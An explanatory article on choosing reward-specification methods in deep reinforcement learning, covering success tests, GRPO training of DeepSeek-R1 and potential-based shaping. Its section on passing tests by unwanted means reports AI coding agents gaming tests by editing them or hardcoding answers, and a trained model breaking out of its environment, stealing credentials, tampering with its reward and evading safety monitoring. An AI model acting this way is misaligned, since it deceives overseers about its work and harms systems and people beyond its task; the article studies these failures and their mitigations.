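# Why no single reward-specification method suits every deep reinforcement learning application, and how to choose among them

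## What a reward function has to do, and the claim that no one method supplies it everywhere

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, the reward. Over many rounds, the learning algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so the reward function, the rule that turns events into rewards, has to describe the whole task. Reward specification means supplying that function, whether someone writes it by hand or a program learns it from people.

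A large advantage of learning from a reward function is that the designer only needs to know how to rate attempts at a task, not how to do it, and the designer's own skill does not limit the agent's (Roy, 2024, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). A program surpassed the best human Go player this way in 2016. However, somebody has to produce the reward function. Many researchers never face this problem because most published research uses benchmarks that come with one, but anyone who introduces a new task faces it immediately.

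### States, policies and returns

The standard model of the situation is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states the agent can be in, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function R(s, a), which assigns a number to taking action a in state s. The next state depends only on the current state and action, whatever happened before. A policy is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each state, possibly at random with fixed probabilities. One run of states and actions is a trajectory, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it, with later rewards discounted:

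G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, keeps the sum finite when a run never ends and makes early rewards count for more than late ones. Roy's rule of thumb is that the return covers roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is about ten at γ = 0.9 and a hundred at γ = 0.99. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return.

The running example is a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. At each step the agent moves one cell left or right, except that a move left from cell 0 leaves it where it is. Entering cell 4 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other move gives a reward of 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. From cell 2, the best policy moves right twice. The reward comes on the second move and is discounted once, so the return is 0.9. An agent that goes left first and then turns round needs four moves, so its return is 0.9³, or 0.729.

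Anyone can work out the optimal policy for this corridor by hand, and so can quickly check whether a proposed reward function has the intended effect. Most real problems have far too many states for that. A robot's camera, for example, can produce more distinct images than any computer could list in a table, so deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to represent the policy or to estimate the return from each action.

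This means that testing a reward takes a lot of time and computation. A designer who changes the reward has to train the network again to see the effect, and until training converges, odd behaviour may come from unfinished learning rather than the reward. Roy describes the usual practice as manual trial and error, with one full training run per revision. Projects often run hundreds of experiments in parallel, too many for anyone to inspect each agent's behaviour. Shorter runs take less computation, but Bahrpeyma (2026) warns in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the choice between candidate rewards is then sensitive to the random seed, the arbitrary number used to generate a run's random events.

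### Two jobs for one function

A reward function has to make the wanted behaviour optimal and let the agent find that behaviour in reasonable time. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, calls these properties invariance and informativeness. A designed reward is invariant if every policy optimal under it is also optimal for the original task. It is informative to the extent that it speeds up learning.

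The corridor's reward makes the intended behaviour optimal, since the best policy from every cell is to go right, but learning from it can be slow. It is a sparse reward, meaning one given only at rare events such as success. Until the agent first reaches cell 4, it receives only zeros and has no basis for preferring either direction. An agent that moves at random from cell 0 needs 20 steps on average to reach cell 4, which is tolerable. If the goal were 100 moves away, the average would be 10,100 steps. A wrong move in the corridor sets the agent back only one cell. If a task instead requires twenty correct choices in a row between two actions, and any mistake sends the agent back to the start, random behaviour succeeds about once in a million attempts.

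A dense reward gives the agent feedback on most steps. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) compares a sparse and a dense reward for reaching a goal state. The sparse reward is 1 when the agent has reached the goal and 0 otherwise, while the dense reward is minus the distance to the goal. The dense reward reflects the agent's progress at every step, but it can also make the wrong behaviour optimal. In the simplest case, which *IncentRL* (2026) describes, the agent has to move away from the goal to reach a door.

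A reward based on distance to the goal can make standing still the optimal policy. Suppose the agent receives the negative of its distance at each step, a wall separates it from a goal in the very next cell, and the only door is five cells along the wall. An agent that stands still remains at distance 1 and collects −1 per step, for a return of −10 at a discount of 0.9. An agent that walks round passes through distances 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and back down to 0, for a return of about −23, so standing still is better. At a discount of 0.99 the order reverses, because standing still now returns −100 and the detour returns slightly more than −35. Only the discount has changed, which many people would regard as a technical setting. Roy lists the effect of discounting among the reasons why it is hard to foresee what a change to a reward will do.

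A dense reward is not necessarily informative. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid in which the goal gives +10 and every other state gives −1. That reward is dense, but it is the same everywhere except at the goal, so it doesn't show the learner which way to go. Even so, *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) reports experiments, in environments small enough for a table of states, where penalising each step led to faster learning than rewarding the goal. One reason is that a learner whose estimates start at zero lowers its estimates for whatever it has already tried, which leads it to try something new.

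The two jobs can conflict, but they don't have to. Bahrpeyma calls them "often competing requirements". Zhou, Sundara Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, construct a family of rewards that does both jobs for tasks that consist of reaching good states and avoiding bad ones. They prove that the resulting policies are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy does better on one of their criteria without doing worse on another, and they find that agents learn quickly from these rewards. The result applies where someone can sort states into better and worse in advance, which is the hard part for many tasks.

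Specifying a reward is hard because designers can seldom measure what they care about. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) uses a car journey as an example. The designer wants few collisions and a comfortable passenger, but has to rely on what the car can record, such as peak acceleration or a satisfaction score. A reward built from such stand-ins is called a proxy reward, and training maximises it rather than what the designer wants. The two usually agree, since a crash causes a sharp spike in acceleration, but a slow scrape along a row of parked cars would cause hardly any.

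Reward hacking is behaviour that earns high proxy reward without doing what the designer wanted. Devidze repeats a textbook example, a robot that is rewarded for collecting rubbish and can therefore earn more by making new rubbish to collect. The robot's policy is optimal for the reward it was trained on. Roy's explanation is that a designer writes the reward with certain scenarios in mind, but an agent exploring a large environment ends up in others. Reward hacking appears to get worse as the algorithms get better. Shi and Knox point to studies in which even expert practitioners, who arrived at their rewards by trial and error, ended up with reward hacking and redundant terms.

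Failures at the two jobs look different during training. If the reward gives too little guidance, the return stays flat, so the designer can see from the graph that the run has failed. If the reward makes the wrong behaviour optimal, the return climbs just as it would in a successful run, and the designer can find the mistake only by watching what the agent does.

### Roy's claim and his division of the methods

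In a doctoral thesis, Roy surveys ways of specifying a reward, adds four methods, and concludes that "there is no one-size-fits-all solution to these challenges". Roy thinks the appropriate method depends on the available data and the task. Roy draws this conclusion from experience with many methods and does not prove it formally.

Roy divides the methods into two groups. In reward composition, the designer builds the reward from parts they specify. These may be extra guidance on top of a sparse reward, auxiliary tasks (things the network learns to predict alongside its main task, such as a robot's own velocity), or several objectives that the agent must balance. In reward modelling, a program learns the reward function from demonstrations, preferences or language supplied by people. People who favour modelling argue that a hand-written reward for a complex task will always leave something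 out.

Each method asks for something different:

- A success test needs a program that can check whether the agent did the task.
- Reward shaping needs a task reward that already exists and some notion of progress towards it.
- Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, needs demonstrations of the task.
- Preference-based learning needs a judge who can say which of two behaviours is better.
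- A language model that writes the reward needs a description of the task, and one that judges behaviour needs a readable record of it as well.

Constraints, which Roy counts under composition, need a threshold for each requirement.

Roy's two groups are best read as kinds of components that a designer can combine, since recent systems draw on both. Shi and Knox have the designer choose the terms of the reward and then fit their weights to preferences. In *CoRe*, Ni, Lu and Cai (2026) add a reward written from knowledge of the task to one learned from preferences over videos, on the grounds that hand-written rewards are hard to specify and learned ones are inefficient and unstable to train with.

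### The argument in premises

Roy does not set the claim out as a formal argument, but the reasoning behind it comes down to this:

1. Methods of reward specification need different inputs.
2. They guarantee different things.
3. Applications differ in the inputs they offer and in the errors they tolerate.
4. Therefore no method is best in every application.

Bahrpeyma compares twelve families of methods that adjust rewards or related guidance during training. Some require nothing from the designer, some need a plan or a set of rankings, and others need a formal specification of the task or hours of a live trainer's time. The overhead they add to training ranges from negligible to very high, but Bahrpeyma assigned these ratings by judgement and chose the literature by following citations instead of searching systematically.

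Methods differ in the kind of guarantee they offer, as well as its strength. One form of shaping adds the discounted differences of a potential function, which scores states, and this provably leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Anyone can check whether a given reward has the required form. A reward model is a neural network trained to output reward from people's judgements, and Bahrpeyma points out that there is no separate true reward to compare it with. Its safety then depends on the statistical question of whether the model still scores behaviour correctly once the policy has drifted away from the examples the model learned from. Devidze rates six existing techniques on invariance, informativeness and interpretability (how easily a person can understand and debug the reward), and none has all three. A binary reward for success lacks informativeness, hand-placed rewards for subgoals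 lack invariance, and potential-based rewards are hard to interpret because they assign a number to every state and action.

Roy's cases show how much the differences between applications matter. A finished game of chess has a result that a few lines of code can check. Teaching a robot arm by demonstration may require a virtual-reality simulation or a person who guides the arm by hand. Drug design has many known compounds to learn from, but they may be far from the best possible, so imitating them could keep a program from finding anything better. Tolerance for error varies just as widely. If a simulated agent exploits its reward, the designer loses a training run and can try again, but that is not an option once a machine works among people.

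The conclusion does not quite follow from these three premises. They could all be true and one method could still be best everywhere, if it needed only what every application offers and its guarantees were at least as strong as those of its rivals. The argument also needs the premise that no such method exists, and finding one would refute the claim.

Some methods come close, in principle, to suiting every application. In Bahrpeyma's comparison, shaping based on the agent's own value estimates (its running predictions of future return) needs no prior knowledge, adds little overhead and typically preserves the optimal policies. But it supplements an existing task reward, so it can speed up learning but can't specify the task. Devidze proposes a method that aims at all three desired properties, though it relies on a teacher who already has the optimal policy. Language models that write rewards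 need the least from the designer, only a description in words. However, Bahrpeyma rates their overhead as very high and names unverified reward code as their main risk. A combination such as CoRe can cover the weaknesses of its parts. Ni and colleagues report that it outperformed existing approaches on ten simulated robotic manipulation tasks, which is good evidence for combining methods in that kind of work. It also needs the inputs of both parts, and these results don't show whether it would work in most other applications.

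Roy's claim is easy to confuse with the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. They proved that any two search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible objective functions on a finite search space. The theorems concern algorithms that search for the maximum of a given objective, whereas Roy's claim concerns how to supply the objective. The theorems also give equal weight to every possible problem, including vast numbers that have no structure and that nobody will ever want solved, while Roy's claim is only about the applications people actually have. A single method that served all of those applications would therefore disprove Roy's claim without contradicting the theorems.

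## Rewards computed by a test of success

The simplest source of reward is a success test, which gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for anything else. Language model researchers call this a verifiable reward. Many tasks besides chess have such a test. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, unit tests compare a program's outputs with the right ones, and a simulator can check whether a block lies inside its target zone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, games and factual questions with an answer in a database as areas where a program can check for success.

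### From a verdict to a better policy

Take a language model that is learning to solve maths problems with known answers. The model is the policy, since it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and one written answer is a trajectory. Training repeats three steps:

1. The model writes an answer y to a problem q.
2. The test compares the final result with the reference answer and returns a reward r of 1 or 0.
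3. The learning algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that answers like those that passed become more probable.

The third step relies on a formula for how the chance of passing changes with the weights:

∇P(pass) = E[ r(y) · ∇ log π(y | q) ]

Here π(y | q) is the probability that the model writes answer y, E is the average over the answers it writes, and ∇ is the direction of change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. The test enters the formula only through r(y), so it can be any program, and the algorithm doesn't need information about why an answer passed. One weakness is that failed answers add nothing to the average, so if the model never passes, the formula gives no direction in which to change the weights.

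In practice, algorithms compare attempts with one another. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained two language models with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of answers to the same problem and gives each one an advantage:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

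If 4 of 16 answers pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer passes, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success has more influence than a common one. GRPO makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. It limits how much a single update can gain from changing an answer's probability, and penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself.

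Every word of an answer gets the same advantage. If the model makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right result, the update reinforces the mistake along with the correction. This mostly averages out, because mistakes are more common in answers that fail, but only over many attempts. DeepSeek's first model went through 10,400 training steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers.

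The test checks only the result, so it needs no demonstrations and does not limit the policy to human skill. Guo and colleagues skipped the usual first stage, training on worked examples, because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would restrict what the model could discover. But a pass-or-fail test still limits what the policy can learn. It stops providing a useful training signal once the policy passes nearly every time, and it gives a clumsy proof the same reward as an elegant one.

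### How DeepSeek-R1 divided its rewards

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rewards computed only by rules. The model received an accuracy reward plus a format reward for placing its reasoning between set markers. For mathematics, it had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a program could compare it with the reference answer. For code, a compiler and a set of test cases checked the output. The training data included 26,000 maths questions, 17,000 programming competition problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems.

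Guo and colleagues excluded mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. Proof checkers such as Lean, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* includes among its verifiers, can determine it if the model writes its proof in a formal language. The team also had to create test cases for code, since the competition sites don't publish theirs. They had an older language model write programs that generate inputs, discarded the cases that known correct solutions failed, and then chose cases that known incorrect solutions failed.

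The team did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because the models are vulnerable to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates the process.

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It reached 86.7% when the team took the most common of 16 answers to each question. Both scores are well above the average human competitor's. The training took about 101,000 hours of processor time, which Guo and colleagues price at $202,000, excluding the base model. However, R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and open-ended questions.

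The team built the second model, DeepSeek-R1, to fix this. They first trained it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then alternated between reinforcement learning and supervised training. In the last stage, rules still scored answers in mathematics, code and logic, but two learned models scored answers to general questions, one for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. The helpfulness model had learned from 66,000 pairs of answers that a language model had compared, and the harmlessness model from 106,000 answers labelled safe or unsafe. Another rule rewarded answers for the share of their words in the right language, which made the text more readable but slightly reduced performance.

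| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 before its last stage | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics, % correct) | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces (programming, percentile among human competitors) | 80.4 | 92.1 | 96.3 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions, %) | 46.6 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers, %) | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The last stage barely changed the mathematics score but raised the share of preferred answers by 25 points, as expected if each kind of reward improves what it measures. This gain may be somewhat inflated, because a language model judges the answers in AlpacaEval and the helpfulness reward was trained on another language model's judgements.

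Guo and colleagues used the learned rewards only for the final 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps because, as they had feared, longer training led to reward hacking. In one run the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell, an example of the over-optimisation that affects reward models in general. DeepSeek-R1 is good evidence for Roy's claim as well as for success tests, because the team found that training a single model required a different source of reward for each kind of question.

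### How far success tests reach in 2026

*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training on verifiable rewards as now the dominant way to turn a language model into a reasoning model. The tasks have become much larger. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1 because the tests took too long to run. R1 fixed 49.2% of the real software faults in one benchmark, compared with 42.0% for the company's earlier model. By November 2026, the training of coding agents relied mostly on such tests, according to *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026). The agent receives a snapshot of a real software project and a description of a fault, and hidden tests decide the reward.

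*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programs to build, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel with about 110,000 lines in the reference version. On every task, the agents passed nearly all the tests they could see. This doesn't show how much of their ability came from training on success tests, and passing the visible tests turned out to be weaker evidence of the programs' quality than one would hope.

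Researchers still disagree about whether this training teaches a model new abilities or brings out ones it already had. *ScaleBox* (2026) cites recent evidence that models learn new strategies, but adds that the quality of the checking limits what any such method can achieve. Guo and colleagues lean towards the second view, crediting the base model with much of the potential that training released. If they are right, success tests will work best on problems that the model already sometimes solves.

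### Passing the test by unwanted means

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes a well-known example of a reward that missed its purpose. Researchers trained an agent to maximize its score in a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, assuming that a high score meant a good race. But the score came from hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared, and it scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. DeepMind (2020) classes the targets as a shaping reward, which is fair because no part of the score depended on finishing. A reward for crossing the finish line would have given the agent nothing for circling.

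A test suite can check whether a language model's code works, but only on a limited number of cases. Gui lists some familiar exploits: the model edits or deletes the tests, writes special cases for the test inputs, or makes the program exit early with a success signal.

How often models hack the reward varies greatly with the setting. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reports that OpenAI's o3 did so in 0.7% of runs on one collection of tasks and over 43 times as often on another, including every run of one task. The main explanation METR suggests is that o3 could see the entire scoring function in the second collection, although those tasks may also have been harder. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports far more hacking on problems with ambiguous descriptions, though all three commercial coding agents it tested hacked some of the clear ones.

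Some evidence suggests that training on success tests contributes to the problem. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the functions that compute the score. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model that learned from rules alone. Thaman compares R1-Zero with a model that had a rate of 0.6% and associates the difference with reinforcement learning. One pair of models isn't enough to confirm this, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's result shows that a high rate isn't inevitable.

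Models seem to exploit tests mainly when tasks are difficult. Models with almost no exploits on Thaman's standard tasks had more on harder versions. Gui found the same pattern in a test of nine coding models on 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, with three runs per task. Although Gui had blocked the network and removed any later version of the code that might contain the fix, nearly every model searched for the fix. The models usually tried to solve the task legitimately first. When that stalled, they searched the project's history, then the raw storage beneath it, and finally the rest of the disk.

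Gui argues that models learned this habit in training environments that leaked the answer. That is plausible, but the study observed only finished models, not their training. It also includes listing the installed software in its most severe category. A programmer might do that for ordinary reasons, so some of the recorded behaviour may be innocent.

Studies differ on whether stronger models cheat more. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), where the tasks have no honest solution and every pass is therefore a cheat, stronger models generally cheated more. Zhao and colleagues found that stronger models hacked less, and *EvilGenie* reports that hacking declined over time among Anthropic's reasoning models. A likely explanation is that greater ability helps models find both honest solutions and exploits. When an honest solution exists, a stronger model is more likely to find it and has less use for an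 exploit, but on an impossible task it can pass only by cheating.

Zhao and colleagues wrote two sets of tests for each program and measured reward hacking as the gap between the two pass rates. The visible set checks each feature separately and the hidden set checks combinations of the same features, so a program that meets the specification should pass both. For a database, the visible tests might check joining, grouping and filtering one at a time, while a hidden test combines all three in one query. The gap never exceeded 21 percentage points on programs with a reference version under 10,000 lines. On those over 25,000 lines it reached 100, meaning that a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. Further rounds of revision didn't reliably close the gap.

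One agent asked to build a compiler produced 2,900 lines that looked up the answers to the visible tests. Other gaps came from features that worked separately but didn't share information, which could equally result from poor engineering. The measure counts both as hacking, so it overstates how often agents deliberately exploit tests. Whether the exploit was deliberate matters less to a designer deciding whether to trust a program that passes.

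Habits learned from bad tests can also spread to other behaviour. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Anthropic model on 80 environments they knew to be hackable, and it learned to hack them. In simulated security exercises, the model then broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key, in one case after describing the target as real. It also tampered with its own reward function and tried to get round safety monitoring.

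The same model before this training never made an unauthorised attack. This suggests that the training caused the attacks, though the comparison can't separate the effect of the hackable tests from that of a large amount of further reinforcement learning. Where there was no clear grader, or no misbehaviour would raise the score, the model appeared well behaved, and the researchers found no sign of sabotage or self-preservation. The problem is hard to catch because ordinary behaviour checks mostly cover such situations.

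Qi and colleagues recommend searching environments for exploits before training and monitoring transcripts during it. They also suggest inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that an exploit is allowed, so that it is less likely to learn a general habit of breaking rules. In an assessment of security incidents involving its models, Anthropic describes renewed work to repair or remove environments that reward bad behaviour, but warns that reward hacking gets harder to reduce as models advance. Hiding the tests and isolating the agent, as Gui did, stops the exploits from increasing the reward. Tests that the agent never trains on, like those of Zhao and colleagues, show whether a high score reflects success at the task.

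### When success is too rare to learn from

When a verifiable reward is sparse, the agent may never succeed during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* omits this problem and names false passes as the only way a verifiable reward can fail.

The corridor shows how quickly success becomes rare as the goal moves further away. Let the agent start in cell 0, move left or right at random, and stop after 100 steps. Its position behaves like an ordinary random walk folded over at the wall, so it reaches cell n exactly when the unfolded walk reaches either n or −(n + 1). The binomial distribution then gives the chance of success:

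| Moves to the goal | Chance of success in 100 steps | Average number of episodes to the first success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.8% | 1 |
| 10 | 59% | 1.7 |
| 20 | 8.1% | 12 |
| 30 | 0.44% | 225 |
| 40 | 0.0087% | 11,400 |
| 50 | 0.000055% | 1.8 million |

Each extra ten cells reduces the chance of success by a larger factor than the ten before. To reach a goal 100 moves away, the agent would have to go right every time, which has a chance of about 1 in 10³⁰.

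The time limit causes much of the difficulty of reaching a distant goal by chance. With no limit, a random walker would need 2,550 steps on average to reach a goal 50 moves away. With a restart every 100 steps, it needs about 180 million. Raising the limit to 1,000 steps increases the chance of success per episode to 22%. A designer whose agent earns only zero rewards should check the episode length before changing the reward. Longer episodes don't help in tasks where one mistake ruins the attempt, such as a proof in which the agent never revisits a false step.

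Language models have the same difficulty. If all 16 answers in a group fail, their rewards are equal and give GRPO no training signal. This happens in 85% of groups for a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, and in 98% for one that it solves 0.1% of the time. Problems that the model always solves give no signal either, which is why Gui looks for tasks on which the reward varies between attempts. R1-Zero had a good start because its initial average on AIME was 15.6%. A model that solves a problem that often gets at least one correct answer in 93% of groups.

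Most remedies make early success more common. The designer can begin with easier versions of the task, start from a policy already trained on examples, or use reward shaping.

### When a success test should come first

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, advises making a task verifiable if possible. A program gives the same output the same score every time, using almost no compute, and the designer can work out what behaviour it encourages. The advice is sound if passing the test requires doing the whole task, including the parts the designer didn't think to mention, and if the agent can't access the answer or the scoring code. In large software projects, an agent can often pass the tests without doing the whole task, so the designer needs a second set of tests to check the result.

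The untrained policy also has to succeed sometimes, which is easy to check by running it a few hundred times and counting the successes. If it passes in perhaps a few per cent to most of the runs, training can begin with the test alone. If it never passes, the test can still define the task, but the agent will need help to get started.

Finally, the agent will fail very often, so attempts must use few resources and failures must be harmless. Millions of wrong answers to a maths problem use only computing time, and a simulated robot can drop a block repeatedly without damage, but a real robot wears out and can injure someone. Essays and advice fail an earlier condition, because no program can tell whether they are good. For these, designers use human judgements or written rubrics that a language model applies.

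## Reward shaping: guidance added to a known reward

When an agent almost never passes a success test, the designer can use reward shaping, which keeps the test as the definition of the task and adds smaller rewards for progress towards passing it. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace the idea to B. F. Skinner, who proposed in 1938 to train animals in complex behaviour by guiding them through simple actions.

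### Bonuses that change the task

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their explanation that the reward function rewarded this behaviour. Part of every circle heads towards the goal and earns the bonus, while the rest brings no penalty. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a football-playing agent rewarded for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

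The same thing happens in the corridor if the designer adds a bonus of 0.5 for every step to the right. An agent in cell 2 that goes straight to the goal gets 0.5 for the first step and 1.5 for the second, which is discounted once, so its return is 1.85. An agent that steps right and left for ever gets the bonus on every other step:

0.5 + 0.9² × 0.5 + 0.9⁴ × 0.5 + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.81) = 2.63

The best policy now never reaches the goal.

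A bonus below about 0.27 per step would have been harmless, because going to the goal would still be the best policy from every cell. But this limit depends on the discount factor, and at 0.99 it falls to about 0.02. A bonus of 0.2 is safe at a discount of 0.9, but at 0.99 it makes the loop worth 10 and the goal 1.4. In a task with more states than anyone can list, the designer has no practical way to calculate the limit.

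### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of bonus that is safe at any size. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which gives every state a score, and adds this reward to each move from a state s to a state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares the potential to height in a landscape. The agent gains reward by climbing and loses it by descending, so it can't accumulate extra reward by moving in a loop.

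The proof takes a few lines. Over an episode of T steps, the shaping rewards add this to the return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on. Only −Φ(s₀) and γᵀΦ(s_T) remain. If the potential is zero in the final state, the shaped return G′ is

G′ = G − Φ(s₀)

If the episode never ends, the last term approaches zero and the result is the same. The agent's choices don't affect its starting state, so shaping subtracts the same amount from every policy's return. The best policy therefore remains the best and, as Klassen points out, a nearly optimal policy also remains nearly optimal.

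If Φ(s) = s in the corridor and Φ = 0 at the goal, an agent that starts in cell 2 receives 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7 for its first step right. It then receives 1 + 0 − 3 = −2 for the step into the goal, or −1.8 after discounting, so its return is −1.1. An agent that moves back and forth between cells 2 and 3 forever receives 0.7 for each step right and 0.9 × 2 − 3 = −1.2 for each step left, for a discounted return of −2.0.

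| Reward | Return from going to the goal | Return from looping for ever | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| With 0.5 per step right | 1.85 | 2.63 | −0.78 |
| With the potential Φ(s) = s | −1.1 | −2.0 | 0.9 |

The guarantee also covers bad potentials. Rewarding an agent directly for being close to the goal could make it optimal to stand still behind a wall instead of walking round through the door. Suppose the agent instead gets 1 for reaching the goal, and the potential is the negative of the distance to the goal. Standing still then returns 1.0 and walking round returns 1.35, so the detour is optimal. The shaping still favours standing still at first, because the first step towards the door earns −0.8 and standing still earns 0.1, so the agent may take a long time to discover the detour.

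Ng and colleagues also proved the converse that any other kind of added reward may make a suboptimal policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the task. That qualification matters because the bonus of 0.2, which isn't potential-based, still leaves the optimal policy of this corridor unchanged at a discount of 0.9. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) extended the result by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. In 1975, Evan Porteus had published a result similar to the 1999 theorem, according to *Reward Shaping*.

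### Why the potential has to be zero at the end

The proof requires Φ(s_T) to be zero because the last state has no next step in which to subtract its potential. Any potential left there is added to the return, and the agent can change that amount by choosing which state to end in.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this also applies when a time limit cuts an episode short. Suppose episodes in the corridor stop after five steps and the designer leaves the potential of the last cell in place. An agent that starts in cell 2 and steps back and forth is in cell 3 when time runs out, so it keeps 0.9⁵ × 3 = 1.77 of potential that nothing cancels. Its return is −0.23, which is higher than the −1.1 for going to the goal. If the designer sets the potential to zero at the cut-off, looping again returns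 −2.0.

This mistake is easy to make because a time limit is often part of the training software, and someone writing a potential function is thinking about the task rather than the software.

### Shaping as a head start

Many learning algorithms keep a Q-value for each action in each state, an estimate of the future reward from taking that action there. Q-learning, the best known of them, corrects its estimate after every step:

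Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate and the maximum is over the actions available in s′. Wiewiora proved that potential-based shaping has the same effect on this algorithm as changing its initial Q-values. Suppose one learner starts with all its Q-values at zero and receives the shaping reward, while a second starts with Q(s, a) = Φ(s) and receives only the task reward. If both step right from cell 2 of the corridor, the first learner's correction is 0.7 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0.7, and the second's is 0 + 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7. By induction, the corrections stay equal as long as both learners have the same experiences.

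The two learners also choose the same actions. The second learner's Q-values are higher by Φ(s), but this amount is the same for every action in a state, and nearly all rules for choosing an action depend only on the differences between Q-values. If a task is small enough for a table, a designer can therefore skip the shaping rewards and add the potential to the table's initial values. Setting a neural network's initial outputs state by state is difficult, so shaping remains useful in deep reinforcement learning.

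The equivalence explains why shaping can't change the optimal policy, because Q-learning eventually corrects any starting estimates. It also means a bad potential can slow learning as much as bad starting estimates can. Wiewiora warns that if the initial estimates are too low, the time to find the goal can grow exponentially with the size of the task. With optimistic estimates and actions that have predictable results, it grows only polynomially.

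### The guarantee does not cover speed

The ideal potential would be the optimal value function V*, the return that the best policy earns from each state. In the corridor, V* is 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for cells 0 to 3. With Φ = V*, every step right earns 0 and every step left earns less, for example −0.171 from cell 2, so the agent could find the best action by looking one step ahead. But a designer who knew V* would already have solved the task, so in practice the potential is a rough estimate of V*.

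Such estimates can be simple. In one of the 1999 experiments, which Klassen describes, an agent crosses a grid where each step gives a reward of −1. A move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Each move therefore makes about 0.8 cells of progress, so the potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In another experiment, the agent had to collect flags in order, and the potential depended on how many it had. Ng and colleagues report that such potentials substantially reduced learning time. For a robot picking up an object, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using the negative distance between its hand and the object as the potential.

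Shaping can fail even when the guidance is perfect, as Müller and Kudenko found when they used V* itself as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid. A learner whose Q-values started at 0 found the way quickly, but learners that started at 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. If the estimates start too high, each action seems worse than the untried ones once the agent has tried it, so the agent has to try all of them, possibly several times. If they start too low, the first action it tries can seem better than the others even when it is a bad one.

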